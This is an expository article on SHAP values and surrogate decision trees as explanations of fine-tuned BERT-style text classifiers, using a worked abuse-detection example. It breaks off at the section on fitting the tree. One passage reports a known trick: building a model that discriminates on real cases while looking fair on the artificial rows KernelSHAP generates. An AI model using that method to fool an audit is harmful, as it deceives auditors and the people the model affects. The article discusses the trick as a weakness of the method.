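# SHAP values and surrogate decision trees as explanations of fine-tuned transformer text classifiers, and their limits

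## Transformer classifiers, hand-crafted features and explanations after training

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, or a positive or negative film review. Many of the most accurate ones are transformers, neural networks that represent each word as a list of numbers and revise that list according to the other words in the text. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of their own task. The resulting classifier tends to be accurate but hard to interpret, because each prediction depends on about a hundred million learned numbers with no stated meaning.

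People responsible for a transformer text classifier often explain it without examining its internals. They describe each text by a few easily understood hand-crafted features, such as its length or the number of insults in it, and examine how the predictions vary with those features. Two common tools for this are SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, and surrogate decision trees, which are small flowcharts that imitate the classifier. How much either can explain depends on how the transformer processes a text and where the hand-crafted features are introduced.

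In 2026 the obvious alternative to fine-tuning is to prompt a large general-purpose model, which is expensive for routine classification. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard English datasets. On film reviews, the best macro F1 score (an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally) was 96.5 for the prompted models and 94.8 for the fine-tuned ones. On news topics, the prompted models scored 91.4 and the fine-tuned ones 94.6. Classifying a million film reviews cost $12 to $33 with the fine-tuned models and $843 to $2,120 with the prompted ones. Newer models have since replaced both prompted models, so the accuracy comparison will date quickly. Other advantages of fine-tuning seem more likely to last, since an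 organisation can run a fine-tuned model on its own machines, freeze the version, and read off the probability behind each decision. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models also beat prompted large ones at spotting claims that need a citation, in 18 languages.

Demand for explanations also persists, though satisfaction with them is low. In the interviews reported in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 of 15 practitioners named SHAP-based methods, more than named any other method. Only 4 of the 15 said their explanation methods did what they wanted.

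### From a text to a probability

BERT first cuts a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so "cats" may become "cat" plus "s". It also puts a special classification token at the front. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two models that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two passages it belongs to (with a single text, this last vector is the same for every token).

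So far the word "idiot" contributes the same token vector wherever it occurs. Attention changes that. From every token's vector the network computes three shorter ones, known as a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The token's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights. Troxler and Schelldorfer (2023), in *Actuarial Applications of Natural Language Processing Using Transformers*, write the step for a whole text at once:

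Y = A V, where A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a query or key, and the softmax function makes the entries in each row of A positive and sum to one. If the row for "idiot" put a weight of 0.7 on "idiot" and 0.3 on "not", the output for "idiot" would be 0.7 times the first value plus 0.3 times the second. Each layer of the smaller BERT does this twelve times in parallel, combines the results with the incoming vectors, and passes the vector at each position through a small network. The model has twelve such layers. From the second layer on, the values combined in the output for "idiot" already contain information from other tokens, so tracing a prediction back to single words starts to get difficult.

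Most of what the network can do with language comes from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in a corpus of books and Wikipedia articles, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover the picked tokens from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning adds a classifier that multiplies the final vector at the classification token by one row of weights per class. With two classes, this adds only 1,536 weights to the roughly 110 million pretrained ones, which fine-tuning also adjusts.

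The classifier outputs one score per class. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference z between the scores. This difference is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of one class and 1 − p that of the other.

z = log(p / (1 − p)), and therefore p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Log-odds of 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Going from 0 to 2 raises the probability by 38 percentage points, but going from 2 to 4 raises it by only 10. Explanations in log-odds and in probabilities can therefore give the same input quite different weights.

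The messages "You are an idiot, not a genius" and "You are a genius, not an idiot" contain the same seven words, but the first is an insult and the second is more or less a compliment. A bag-of-words model only counts words, so it receives identical input for both and has to return the same answer. BERT receives the same tokens in different positions, so the attention weights and everything computed from them can differ. Without the position vectors, BERT would also return one answer for both, because attention alone ignores order. "Contextual" means that the effect of a word on the prediction depends on the words around it. The contextual part of the prediction is the part the transformer contributes through such effects.

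How much context matters depends on the task. Troxler and Schelldorfer suggest that word counts might be enough to tell car accident reports from fire claims, but not to work out which driver was at fault. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) found that weighted counts of words and short phrases were enough to classify most film reviews correctly. On a dataset of 50,000 reviews, a linear classifier using these counts reached an accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 93.0% for RoBERTa. Models that are sensitive to context can still misinterpret it. Across their models, double negations such as "not without its advantage" were often classified as negative.

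### Hand-crafted features

A hand-crafted feature is a quantity that a person defined in advance. *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment* (2026) starts with 211 for English, including measures of length, vocabulary variety and the mix of parts of speech. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, use 61 to describe school essays. They point out that a feature's name can suggest more than its formula measures. Their "avg_word_frequency" depends only on word length and uses no table of word frequencies. "Response completeness" rises with the number of sentences up to five and then stays constant.

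All 61 features are text-derived, meaning they can be computed from the same text that the transformer receives. External features, such as the age of the sender's account, require information that is not in the text. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) uses an external feature, whether an editor is anonymous, to predict whether other editors will undo an edit.

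External and text-derived features are easy to confuse in a spreadsheet, where both are columns, but only an external feature can change while the text stays fixed. The same message can come from a day-old account or a ten-year-old one, whereas adding three exclamation marks to a message also changes the transformer's input. An external feature can also add information that the text does not contain, which a text-derived feature cannot do.

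Whether a feature describes the transformer's input or something outside it depends on what text the model receives. Shanto and colleagues cut their reviews off after 128 tokens, so a word count over a full review would partly measure text that their RoBERTa never processed. In *Explainable text-tabular models for predicting mortality risk in companion animals*, a study of veterinary records, Burton, Farrell and colleagues (2024) added each animal's breed and region to the text, which made these two external facts part of the input.

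A small invented classifier will serve as the running example. It flags abusive messages from three inputs. E is the number of exclamation marks in the message. L is the number of its words that appear on a fixed list of insults. T is a score from a fine-tuned transformer, namely the probability of abuse that it computes from the text alone. A final classifier takes E, L and T and returns the log-odds that the message is abusive. Both E and L are text-derived; the age of the sender's account, if someone added it, would be external. Here are four messages with made-up scores:

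| Message | E | L | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot, not a genius | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| You are a genius, not an idiot | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Congratulations!!! | 3 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Nobody would miss you | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Only T separates the first two messages, and only T raises any alarm about the last. Real insult lists have the same weakness. Wikipedia's earlier vandalism detector, ORES, relied on fixed lists of bad and informal words, and Trokhymovych and colleagues turned to transformers partly because such lists don't account for context. Building the lists for each new language also takes a lot of work.

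### Three arrangements

In arrangement A, a transformer is trained and classifies the texts without the features. Researchers then measure the features on the same texts and relate them to the predictions. Hemenway and Wolfe did this with DeBERTa, a later model related to BERT. They trained six models, one for each combination of three essay prompts and two writing traits, on roughly 12,700 essays per prompt. Then they fitted further models that used the 61 features to predict DeBERTa's scores, not the human markers' scores. In the running example, arrangement A would keep only the transformer and use E and L to explain T.

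A person explaining such a model has the texts, the features and the outputs. The transformer does not take the features as inputs, so any weight a feature receives is a weight in the second model and reflects an association with the transformer's outputs. The idiot and genius messages have the same E and the same L, so these features cannot explain the gap of 0.85 in T.

Arrangement B, fusion, joins the transformer's vector to the features before a final classifier. *Benchmarking Multimodal AutoML for Tabular Data with Text Fields* (Shi, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which a transformer processes the text, small networks process the numbers and categories, and the last layers take the resulting vectors side by side. With BERT, those layers would receive 768 numbers from the text alongside the inputs for E and L. An explanation method can assign a share of the prediction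 to each of these 768 numbers, but the share for a single coordinate is not useful. One can instead treat all 768 as a single block, which gives one share for the whole text, or mask individual words in the input. In *MessageNet* (2023), the transformer block and the metadata block each output only one number per class before the network combines them, which makes it simple to compare the model with and without the metadata.

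Arrangement C is stacking, in which the transformer runs first and its probability becomes one more feature for the final classifier. Both the running example and the Wikipedia system are built this way. Trokhymovych and colleagues fine-tuned four multilingual BERT models, for changed text, inserted text, removed text and page titles. They passed the scores, together with data about the edit and the editor, to a classifier made of many decision trees, with 137 features in all. They used 60% of the training data for the transformers and the other 40% for the final classifier. The split matters because a transformer is usually overconfident on texts it was trained on, and a final classifier trained on the same texts would rely too much on its scores. Wikimedia has continued to work on this kind of software. In February 2026, an engineer reported an addition to the server for a multilingual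 revert-risk model on Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker.

Stacking gives every input to the final classifier a name, which makes it look like the most transparent of the three, but T stands for the output of a whole transformer. Trokhymovych and colleagues show a SHAP explanation for an edit that inserted the line "So, people don't have to see your ugly face". A transformer score for the inserted text was among the most influential inputs. That is useful to a volunteer on patrol, but the explanation doesn't assign a value to "ugly" or to the way "ugly" and "your" combine.

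Studies disagree on which arrangement predicts best. Across 18 datasets, including one for telling toxic social media comments from harmless ones, Shi and colleagues got their best overall results from stacking. Burton and colleagues found that a plain average of a text model's and a table model's predictions beat stacking, with an F1 score of 0.844 against 0.828. Averaging also helps with explanation because the text model's weight is explicit.

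### Explanations after training

SHAP values and surrogate trees are both post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training and leave the model unchanged. The alternative is to use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Post-hoc methods are convenient because many of them need very little access to the model. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) notes that SHAP requires only inputs and outputs. It works even on a commercial service whose internals are secret.

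A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, such as why the system flagged a particular message. When a model classifies someone as at high risk of psychosis, *CHiRPE* (2026) shows clinicians the one sentence from the interview summary that contributed most to that classification. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and analysts often build it by combining local explanations. Burton and colleagues, for instance, averaged the absolute SHAP values for 1,000 test records. Such an average can hide an input that decides a few cases but is irrelevant to the rest.

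An explanation can also convince people without being true of the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a human reader. Both differ from fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's. When Shanto and colleagues applied SHAP to their transformers, they found that words such as "excellent", "captivating" and "boring" were influential, and took this as confirmation that meaningful words drive the predictions. Masking words and observing the output does measure something about the model, but the list is reassuring largely because anyone could have predicted the words on it.

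An explanation can also seem absurd and still be accurate. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, SHAP values indicated that identity words such as "gay" and "jews" contributed to OpenAI's service classifying harmless sentences as hate speech. Those words are absurd reasons to call a sentence hateful, but the explanation may well describe what the classifier does. If so, it has revealed a fault in the classifier.

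Because people choose hand-crafted features for being meaningful, it is especially easy to mistake a feature's importance for evidence that the model contains something corresponding to it. Hemenway and Wolfe, for example, use a feature called "analytical sophistication", which combines measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. They warn that a high importance for this feature does not imply that DeBERTa contains anything corresponding to it, though a teacher would be glad to learn that it drives an essay's score.

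## How SHAP values are computed

A SHAP value is one input's share of the gap between a particular prediction and an average one. The rule for dividing the gap comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people might split what they earn together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Others had applied it to statistical models before *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

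### The formula

Let v(S) be the amount that a set S of players can earn without the others. With M players in all, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the amount i adds by joining S. The first bracket is the probability that, if the players arrive in random order, the players before i are exactly those in S. So a player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds on arrival.

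In SHAP, the players are a model's inputs, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. Most trained classifiers need a value for every input, so the software simulates absence by masking. It takes a background sample of other messages, for example 100, and copies the inputs in S from the message being explained into each of them. Then it runs the classifier on the 100 modified messages and averages the outputs. The result is the average output over the background sample when S is empty, and the prediction for the message being explained when S contains every input.

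Suppose the abuse classifier from the running example receives the message "You are an idiot!!!", with three exclamation marks (E), one listed insult (L) and a high transformer score (T). Masking gives these invented log-odds:

| Inputs present | none | E | L | T | E, L | E, T | L, T | E, L, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of abuse | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

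The background average of −2 corresponds to a 12% probability of abuse, and the prediction of 1.5 corresponds to 82%. The SHAP values of the three inputs must add up to the difference between −2 and 1.5, which is 3.5.

Take the order E, L, T. E moves the log-odds from −2 to −1.5 and so adds 0.5. L moves them from −1.5 to 0, adding 1.5, and T moves them from 0 to 1.5, adding another 1.5. If T arrives before L, however, L adds nothing, because E and T already produce 1.5 without it. There are six possible orders:

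| Order of arrival | E adds | L adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, L, T | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| E, T, L | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| L, E, T | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| L, T, E | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| T, E, L | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| T, L, E | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The formula gets there with four terms per input. With three players, its weights are 1/3 for joining the empty set, 1/6 for joining each single player and 1/3 for joining the other two together:

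E: 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5

L: 1/3 × 1.5 + 1/6 × 1.5 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.75

T: 1/3 × 3 + 1/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.5 = 2.25

Adding the three values to the starting value gives the prediction: −2 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 2.25 = 1.5. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

Local accuracy holds on any scale, but each feature's share of the total depends on the scale. If the analyst converts the eight outputs to probabilities before computing SHAP values, E receives 8.5 percentage points, L 13.9 and T 47.5. T's share rises from 64% to 68%, and E's falls from 14% to 12%.

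### Credit for a redundant input

L adds nothing once T is present, presumably because the transformer has already responded to the word "idiot". L still receives 0.75, all of it from the three orders in which L is added before T. Masking L with E and T in place leaves the log-odds unchanged, so the 0.75 is not the amount by which they would fall without the insult count.

Whether L deserves the credit depends on what one wants to know. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the winnings of three men in a story. The men win as many dollars as the highest number of questions any of them answers correctly. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they win $5, and the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common division people chose agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. Shapley values seem a decent way to share winnings, but they are a poor guide to what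 would have happened without the second man, since the prize would still have been $5.

SHAP interaction values (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*) show the overlap by giving credit to pairs of inputs as well as to single ones. In the running example, E gets 0.5, L gets 1.5 and T gets 3. The pair of L and T gets −1.5 because the two largely repeat each other. Ordinary SHAP values split each pair's amount equally between its members, so L and T each lose 0.75, leaving L with 0.75 and T with 2.25.

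*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which an input that is irrelevant to a prediction gets a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero. An input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction, meaning that removing any input from the set would break the guarantee. These constructed cases show that the mismatch can occur, but not how often it occurs in classifiers trained on real data.

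### The axioms

Shapley argued for his rule on the grounds that it is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the total (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every set must receive the same share (symmetry), and a player who adds nothing to any set must receive nothing (dummy). If the payoffs of two games are added together, each player's share in the combined game must be the sum of their shares in the two games (additivity).

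Lundberg and Lee proved a similar result for explanations that give each input one number and add the numbers up. Local accuracy takes the place of efficiency. Missingness requires that an input missing from the case get zero. Consistency requires that an input's value not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every set. For a given way of simulating absence, only Shapley values satisfy all three.

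Some older methods violate consistency. Lundberg and colleagues describe a small decision tree that outputs a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. A modified tree adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, so cough now matters more. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the SHAP value of cough for a patient with both symptoms rises from 30 to 35. An earlier method follows only the order in which the tree splits on the symptoms. Its value for cough falls from 40 to 25 because the modified tree splits on cough first.

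Additivity is the axiom with the weakest intuitive support. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept the uniqueness proof but point out that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning when the "game" is a prediction. They argue that Shapley values suit additive models but tell us little about others. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and the inputs are independent with mean zero, then x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1 give an output of 1, and each input receives 0.5. Masking either input brings the average output to zero, so both get equal credit despite their different sizes. The same even split occurs for any product of independent inputs with mean zero.

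### KernelSHAP

Three inputs form eight sets, twenty form about a million, and the 137 features of Wikipedia's vandalism detector form about 10⁴¹. Software therefore either samples the sets or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, takes the sampling route and works with any model. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. Write each set as a row of M zeros and ones, with a one for each input present, and fit the equation

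g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

to the outputs v(S) by weighted least squares. A set with s members gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. For the empty and the full set the weight is infinite, so the fitted equation has to match v exactly at both ends, and this is where local accuracy comes from. With ten inputs, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014, or 70 times less.

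In the running example, the six intermediate sets all have weight 1/3, and the best-fitting coefficients are 0.5, 0.75 and 2.25, as before. For L alone, the equation predicts −1.25, whereas masking gave −0.5. It is also off by 0.75 for T alone, for E with L and for E with T. More computing would not remove these errors, because the regression has already used every set. An equation with one number per input cannot represent the overlap between L and T.

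Solving the full regression for M inputs takes a number of steps that grows as 2^M + M³, so KernelSHAP uses a sample of sets when M is large. The usual procedure, described in the software paper *shapr* (2025), is to draw sets with probabilities proportional to their weights and always include the empty and full sets. Many implementations also add the complement of every set they draw, which makes the estimates much less noisy. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirmed a conjecture that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled sets, so halving the error requires four times as many sets. As M grows, a sample on the order of M(log M)⁴ sets is enough to keep the secondary error terms small, according to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026). For a newer variant called LeverageSHAP, on the order of M(log M)² sets is enough.

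The model must run once per background row for each set, so explaining one message with 1,000 sets and 100 background rows takes 100,000 predictions. That is manageable if the model is a small final classifier that works on stored values of E, L and T. Computing time becomes a serious constraint if every prediction requires running BERT again, as it does when the players are words and a mask token replaces each absent word.

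### What the background sample decides

The background sample also determines what the explanation compares the message with. Suppose a moderation team uses only messages that users have reported, and the average predicted log-odds for these messages are 0.5. The prediction for "You are an idiot!!!" is still 1.5, but the SHAP values now sum to 1 instead of 3.5. An insult count that is high for ordinary messages may be typical of reported ones, in which case L's value would shrink.

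This means that two inputs can play identical roles in a function and receive different SHAP values, which *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) regards as a flaw. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where each input is 1 or 2, and suppose both are 2 in the case being explained. If x₁ = 2 in 90% of cases and x₂ = 2 in only 50%, then x₁ receives 0.1 and x₂ receives 0.5. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends this result because the explanation is supposed to account for a departure from the average output, and the input further from its own average contributes more to that departure. This reply seems right, provided readers know which average the explanation uses.

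Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single reference case to the sample. Their Baseline Shapley method gives each absent input its value from that case, so each set needs only one run of the model and the comparison is explicit. But someone still has to choose the reference. For abusive messages, it could be an empty text, with E and L at zero and T at whatever the transformer returns for it, or a typical polite message. The two choices would probably give different values.

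### TreeSHAP

If the model consists of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm can compute exact SHAP values without going through the sets one by one. TreeSHAP comes from the same 2018 paper as the fever and cough example.

To find v(S) for a single tree, we start at the top. Where the tree splits on an input in S, we follow the branch that fits the message. Where it splits on an absent input, we follow both branches and weight each by the share of training cases that went that way. The weighted average of the leaves reached is v(S). Doing this separately for every set takes time proportional to t × ℓ × 2^M, for t trees with up to ℓ leaves each. TreeSHAP goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each branch, since the Shapley weights depend on set size. This takes time proportional to t × ℓ × d², where d is the depth of the deepest tree. By additivity,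 the values for the whole model are the sums of the values for its trees.

Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP takes 0.08 seconds to explain a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs. Its results also contain no sampling noise. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) reports that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to explain a kidney disease model on records of 10,745 patient visits. Text classifiers built from trees can take TreeSHAP longer to explain. On five text-classification datasets, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) timed TreeSHAP at between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds per text, and presented a method 15 to 30 times faster than the standard software.

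The branch-weighting rule also makes an assumption, because its treatment of absent inputs depends on the order of the tree's splits. For example, a tree might first split on whether T exceeds 0.5. If it doesn't, the output is −3. If it does, the tree splits on E, and the output is 2 for messages with exclamation marks and 1 for those without. T is 0.5 or lower in 80% of the training messages. For "You are an idiot!!!" with E present and T absent, the rule gives 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 2 = −2. The 80% is the share among all training messages, because that is the only share this tree stores. If the tree split on E first, it would store the share among messages with exclamation marks, and the rule would use that instead. Lundberg explained in an email to Sundararajan and Najmi that the rule implicitly assumes "the distribution generated by the tree".

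A second version of TreeSHAP avoids this by using an explicit background sample, as KernelSHAP does. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) calls the two versions path-dependent and background SHAP, and notes that the background version can require a lot of computation. In the widely used Python package shap, the computation grows with the number of messages times the number of background rows, according to *WOODELF-HD* (2026). Explaining 10,000 messages against 1,000 rows would involve ten million pairs. With newer algorithms, the computation grows with the sum of the two numbers, here 11,000. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the package also limits background SHAP to 100 background rows, so analysts who rely on it compare their cases with a rather small sample.

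*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* mentions that some analysts train a set of trees to mimic a more complex model and then run TreeSHAP on the trees. If the complex model is a transformer, the resulting SHAP values are exact for the trees, but they describe the transformer only as far as the trees match it.

### From single predictions to a global ranking

To rank inputs over a whole dataset, analysts usually compute SHAP values for many cases, drop the signs and take the average for each input:

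mean absolute SHAP of input i = (1/n) × ( |φᵢ| for case 1 + … + |φᵢ| for case n )

Without the absolute values, an input that raises half of the predictions and lowers the other half could average to zero. With them, the ranking no longer shows whether an input raises or lowers predictions. The ranking also combines how often an input affects predictions with how strongly it does so. An input with a SHAP value of 2 in five of 100 messages and zero in the rest has a mean of 0.1, and ranks below one with a value of 0.2 in every message. A summary plot with one dot per message shows these two patterns separately, which is a good reason to look at it before the ranking.

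People also use the ranking to decide which inputs to discard, but this can remove an input that the function depends on. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function of two inputs whose data all lie on a ring. The function clearly depends on the first input, but that input's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point of the ring. Masking combines values from different cases, so it also evaluates the function at points off the ring, and they chose the outputs there so that the first input's effects cancel out.

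As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data table independently, so that the rows include combinations of values that never occurred together, then computing the SHAP values on the shuffled table and averaging their absolute values. They proved that if an input's average is small, dropping that input has little effect on the predictions. This holds for KernelSHAP's output even where it approximates the true Shapley values badly. A trained classifier is unlikely to obscure an input's effect as thoroughly as the ring function does, but shuffling takes almost no extra computation.

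### Marginal and conditional averages

The trick with the ring works because masking fills in absent inputs without regard to the ones that are present. This is the marginal (or interventional) treatment:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from all background cases

Here x_S stands for the present inputs, fixed at their values in the message, and X_rest for the absent ones. The conditional (or observational) treatment averages only over cases that agree with the message on the inputs in S:

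v(S) = average of f(X) over cases where X_S = x_S

It fills in the absent inputs with values that are likely given the present ones. The two treatments agree if the inputs are independent. Otherwise they generally give different Shapley values, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

A model with two inputs shows the difference. Let f = 2a, and let b be an exact copy of a that the model doesn't use. Both inputs have a mean of 0, so the average output is 0. In the case being explained, a = b = 1, so the output is 2.

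Under the marginal treatment, v(a) = 2. With only b present, a takes random values and the output averages 0, so v(b) = 0. Whichever input is added first, a contributes 2 and b contributes 0, so these are their SHAP values.

Under the conditional treatment, v(a) is again 2, but v(b) is also 2 because every case with b = 1 also has a = 1. Whichever input is added first contributes 2 and the other contributes nothing, so the SHAP values are both 1.

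Weaker correlations have the same effect to a lesser degree. In the running example, most messages that contain a listed insult have a high transformer score. Marginal masking of T would combine the insult with transformer scores from messages of all kinds, most of them harmless. Conditional masking would combine it with scores from other messages that contain a listed insult, so v(L) would be higher and L would get some credit for T's effect.

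### The dispute over absent features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so in their software, KernelSHAP, they assumed that the inputs were independent and used marginal averages as an approximation. In 2019 and 2020, several groups argued over which average was the right one to use.

Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal average used in the software is correct, and that the theory was wrong to call for a conditional one. They treat the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output, and they distinguish the properties of the real object from the numbers entered into the machine. In the world, b = 1 may be excellent evidence that a = 1. But entering 1 for b doesn't change the number entered for a, so if f = 2a, the output doesn't change either. They concluded that to measure what an input does, one should set it by hand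 and let the other inputs vary as they normally do, which gives the marginal average. They added that researchers trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were making it worse.

They backed the argument with experiments on linear models. In one of these they repeatedly picked four of the 561 measurements in a smartphone dataset, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and checked the SHAP values against a correct answer for each input, defined as its coefficient multiplied by its distance from its mean. Marginal values came closer than conditional values, but for a linear model that definition is exactly the marginal SHAP value. Someone who prefers conditional values would reject that definition, so the experiments add little to the causal argument.

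Sundararajan and Najmi reached a similar conclusion from the axioms. Under the dummy axiom, a player who adds nothing to v gets a value of zero. With conditional averages, v depends on the data as well as the model, so an input that the model never uses can still add to v. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten available inputs, and conditional SHAP gave nonzero values to the other seven. An auditor who had required a model to ignore a sensitive attribute could wrongly conclude from such a result that the model used it.

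They also found a practical problem with computing conditional averages directly from the training data. A continuous input such as T rarely takes the same value twice, so once it is present, the only matching case is likely to be the message itself, and v equals the prediction for that message. If every input has a unique value, the first one added gets all the credit. Averaging over every order then gives all the inputs equal shares, whatever the model computes. In the diabetes data, a tiny amount of random noise made all ten SHAP values identical. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the values then depend on how close a match must be. Other methods estimate how the inputs vary together, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that any error in that estimate carries over into the SHAP values.

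The case against marginal averages is that they require the model's output for inputs that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, where x₃ is always the product of the other two. Masking x₃ alone produces rows in which x₃ is not that product. No such row appears in the training data, so the model's output for it is more or less arbitrary, but that output still enters the explanation. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic cases but not on the artificial rows that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

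Conditional averages have a problem too, because adding a redundant column can change the SHAP values even when no prediction changes. Suppose the eight outputs in the running example were conditional averages, and someone adds a column with T written as a percentage. L now adds something only when it comes before both T and the copy, which happens in a third of the orders instead of half. Its value falls from 0.75 to 0.5, while T and the copy get 1.25 each, or 2.5 together, where T alone had 2.25. Kumar and colleagues show that this happens in general, so two fairness audits of effectively the same model can disagree because one includes a redundant column. One proposed repair uses knowledge of cause and effect to give the credit to the original and none to the copy, but then the values depend on how much the analyst knows about cause and effect. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between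 the two treatments a "catch-22" and conclude that Shapley values are a poor general measure of importance.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that both treatments are useful for different purposes, because marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data. They tested this with two tasks. For the first, they trained a model on lending-site records to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. An applicant who wants to know what to change should therefore get marginal values, since changing an input that the model doesn't use won't change its prediction.

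The second task was to find which genes affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 at random and simulated a response that depended only on those. They then trained a linear model that tends to give weight to only one gene from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values also gave credit to unweighted genes that were correlated with the weighted ones. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further tests. However, a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional averages took six hours.

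The lending test has the same weakness as the experiments by Janzing and colleagues. With a linear model, setting an input to its average removes exactly its marginal SHAP value, so the marginal ranking was almost certain to do best. The conclusion is still sensible, and Chen and colleagues consider marginal values the best choice for most explanations of models. Their reply does not fix the problems that Kumar and colleagues described, but it helps users decide which ones they can accept. The disagreement continues, and *shapr* offers conditional values in R and Python.

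Text classifiers are difficult for both treatments because E, L and T all come from the same message and overlap heavily. If a model also counted words, marginal masking would give it impossible rows, such as one with three words and five insults. Even so, a team that wants to know how its final classifier uses E, L and T should probably choose marginal values, because conditional values would give L credit for the transformer's contribution even if the final classifier ignored L.

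Conditional values make more sense when the question is about an attribute the model doesn't receive. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in a US health survey without giving it body mass index, then included the index in the explanation. The index had a marginal value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, because waist circumference and other inputs carry some of the same information. A moderation team could use the same method to check whether its classifier responds indirectly to a sender's region or age. Chen and colleagues add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find inputs that stand in for a missing attribute.

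## How a surrogate decision tree is fitted and read

A surrogate decision tree imitates the classifier with rules such as "flag the message if it contains a listed insult and an exclamation mark". These rules appeal mainly because a person can apply them by hand to any message. SHAP instead divides a single prediction into contributions from the input features.

### Fitting the tree

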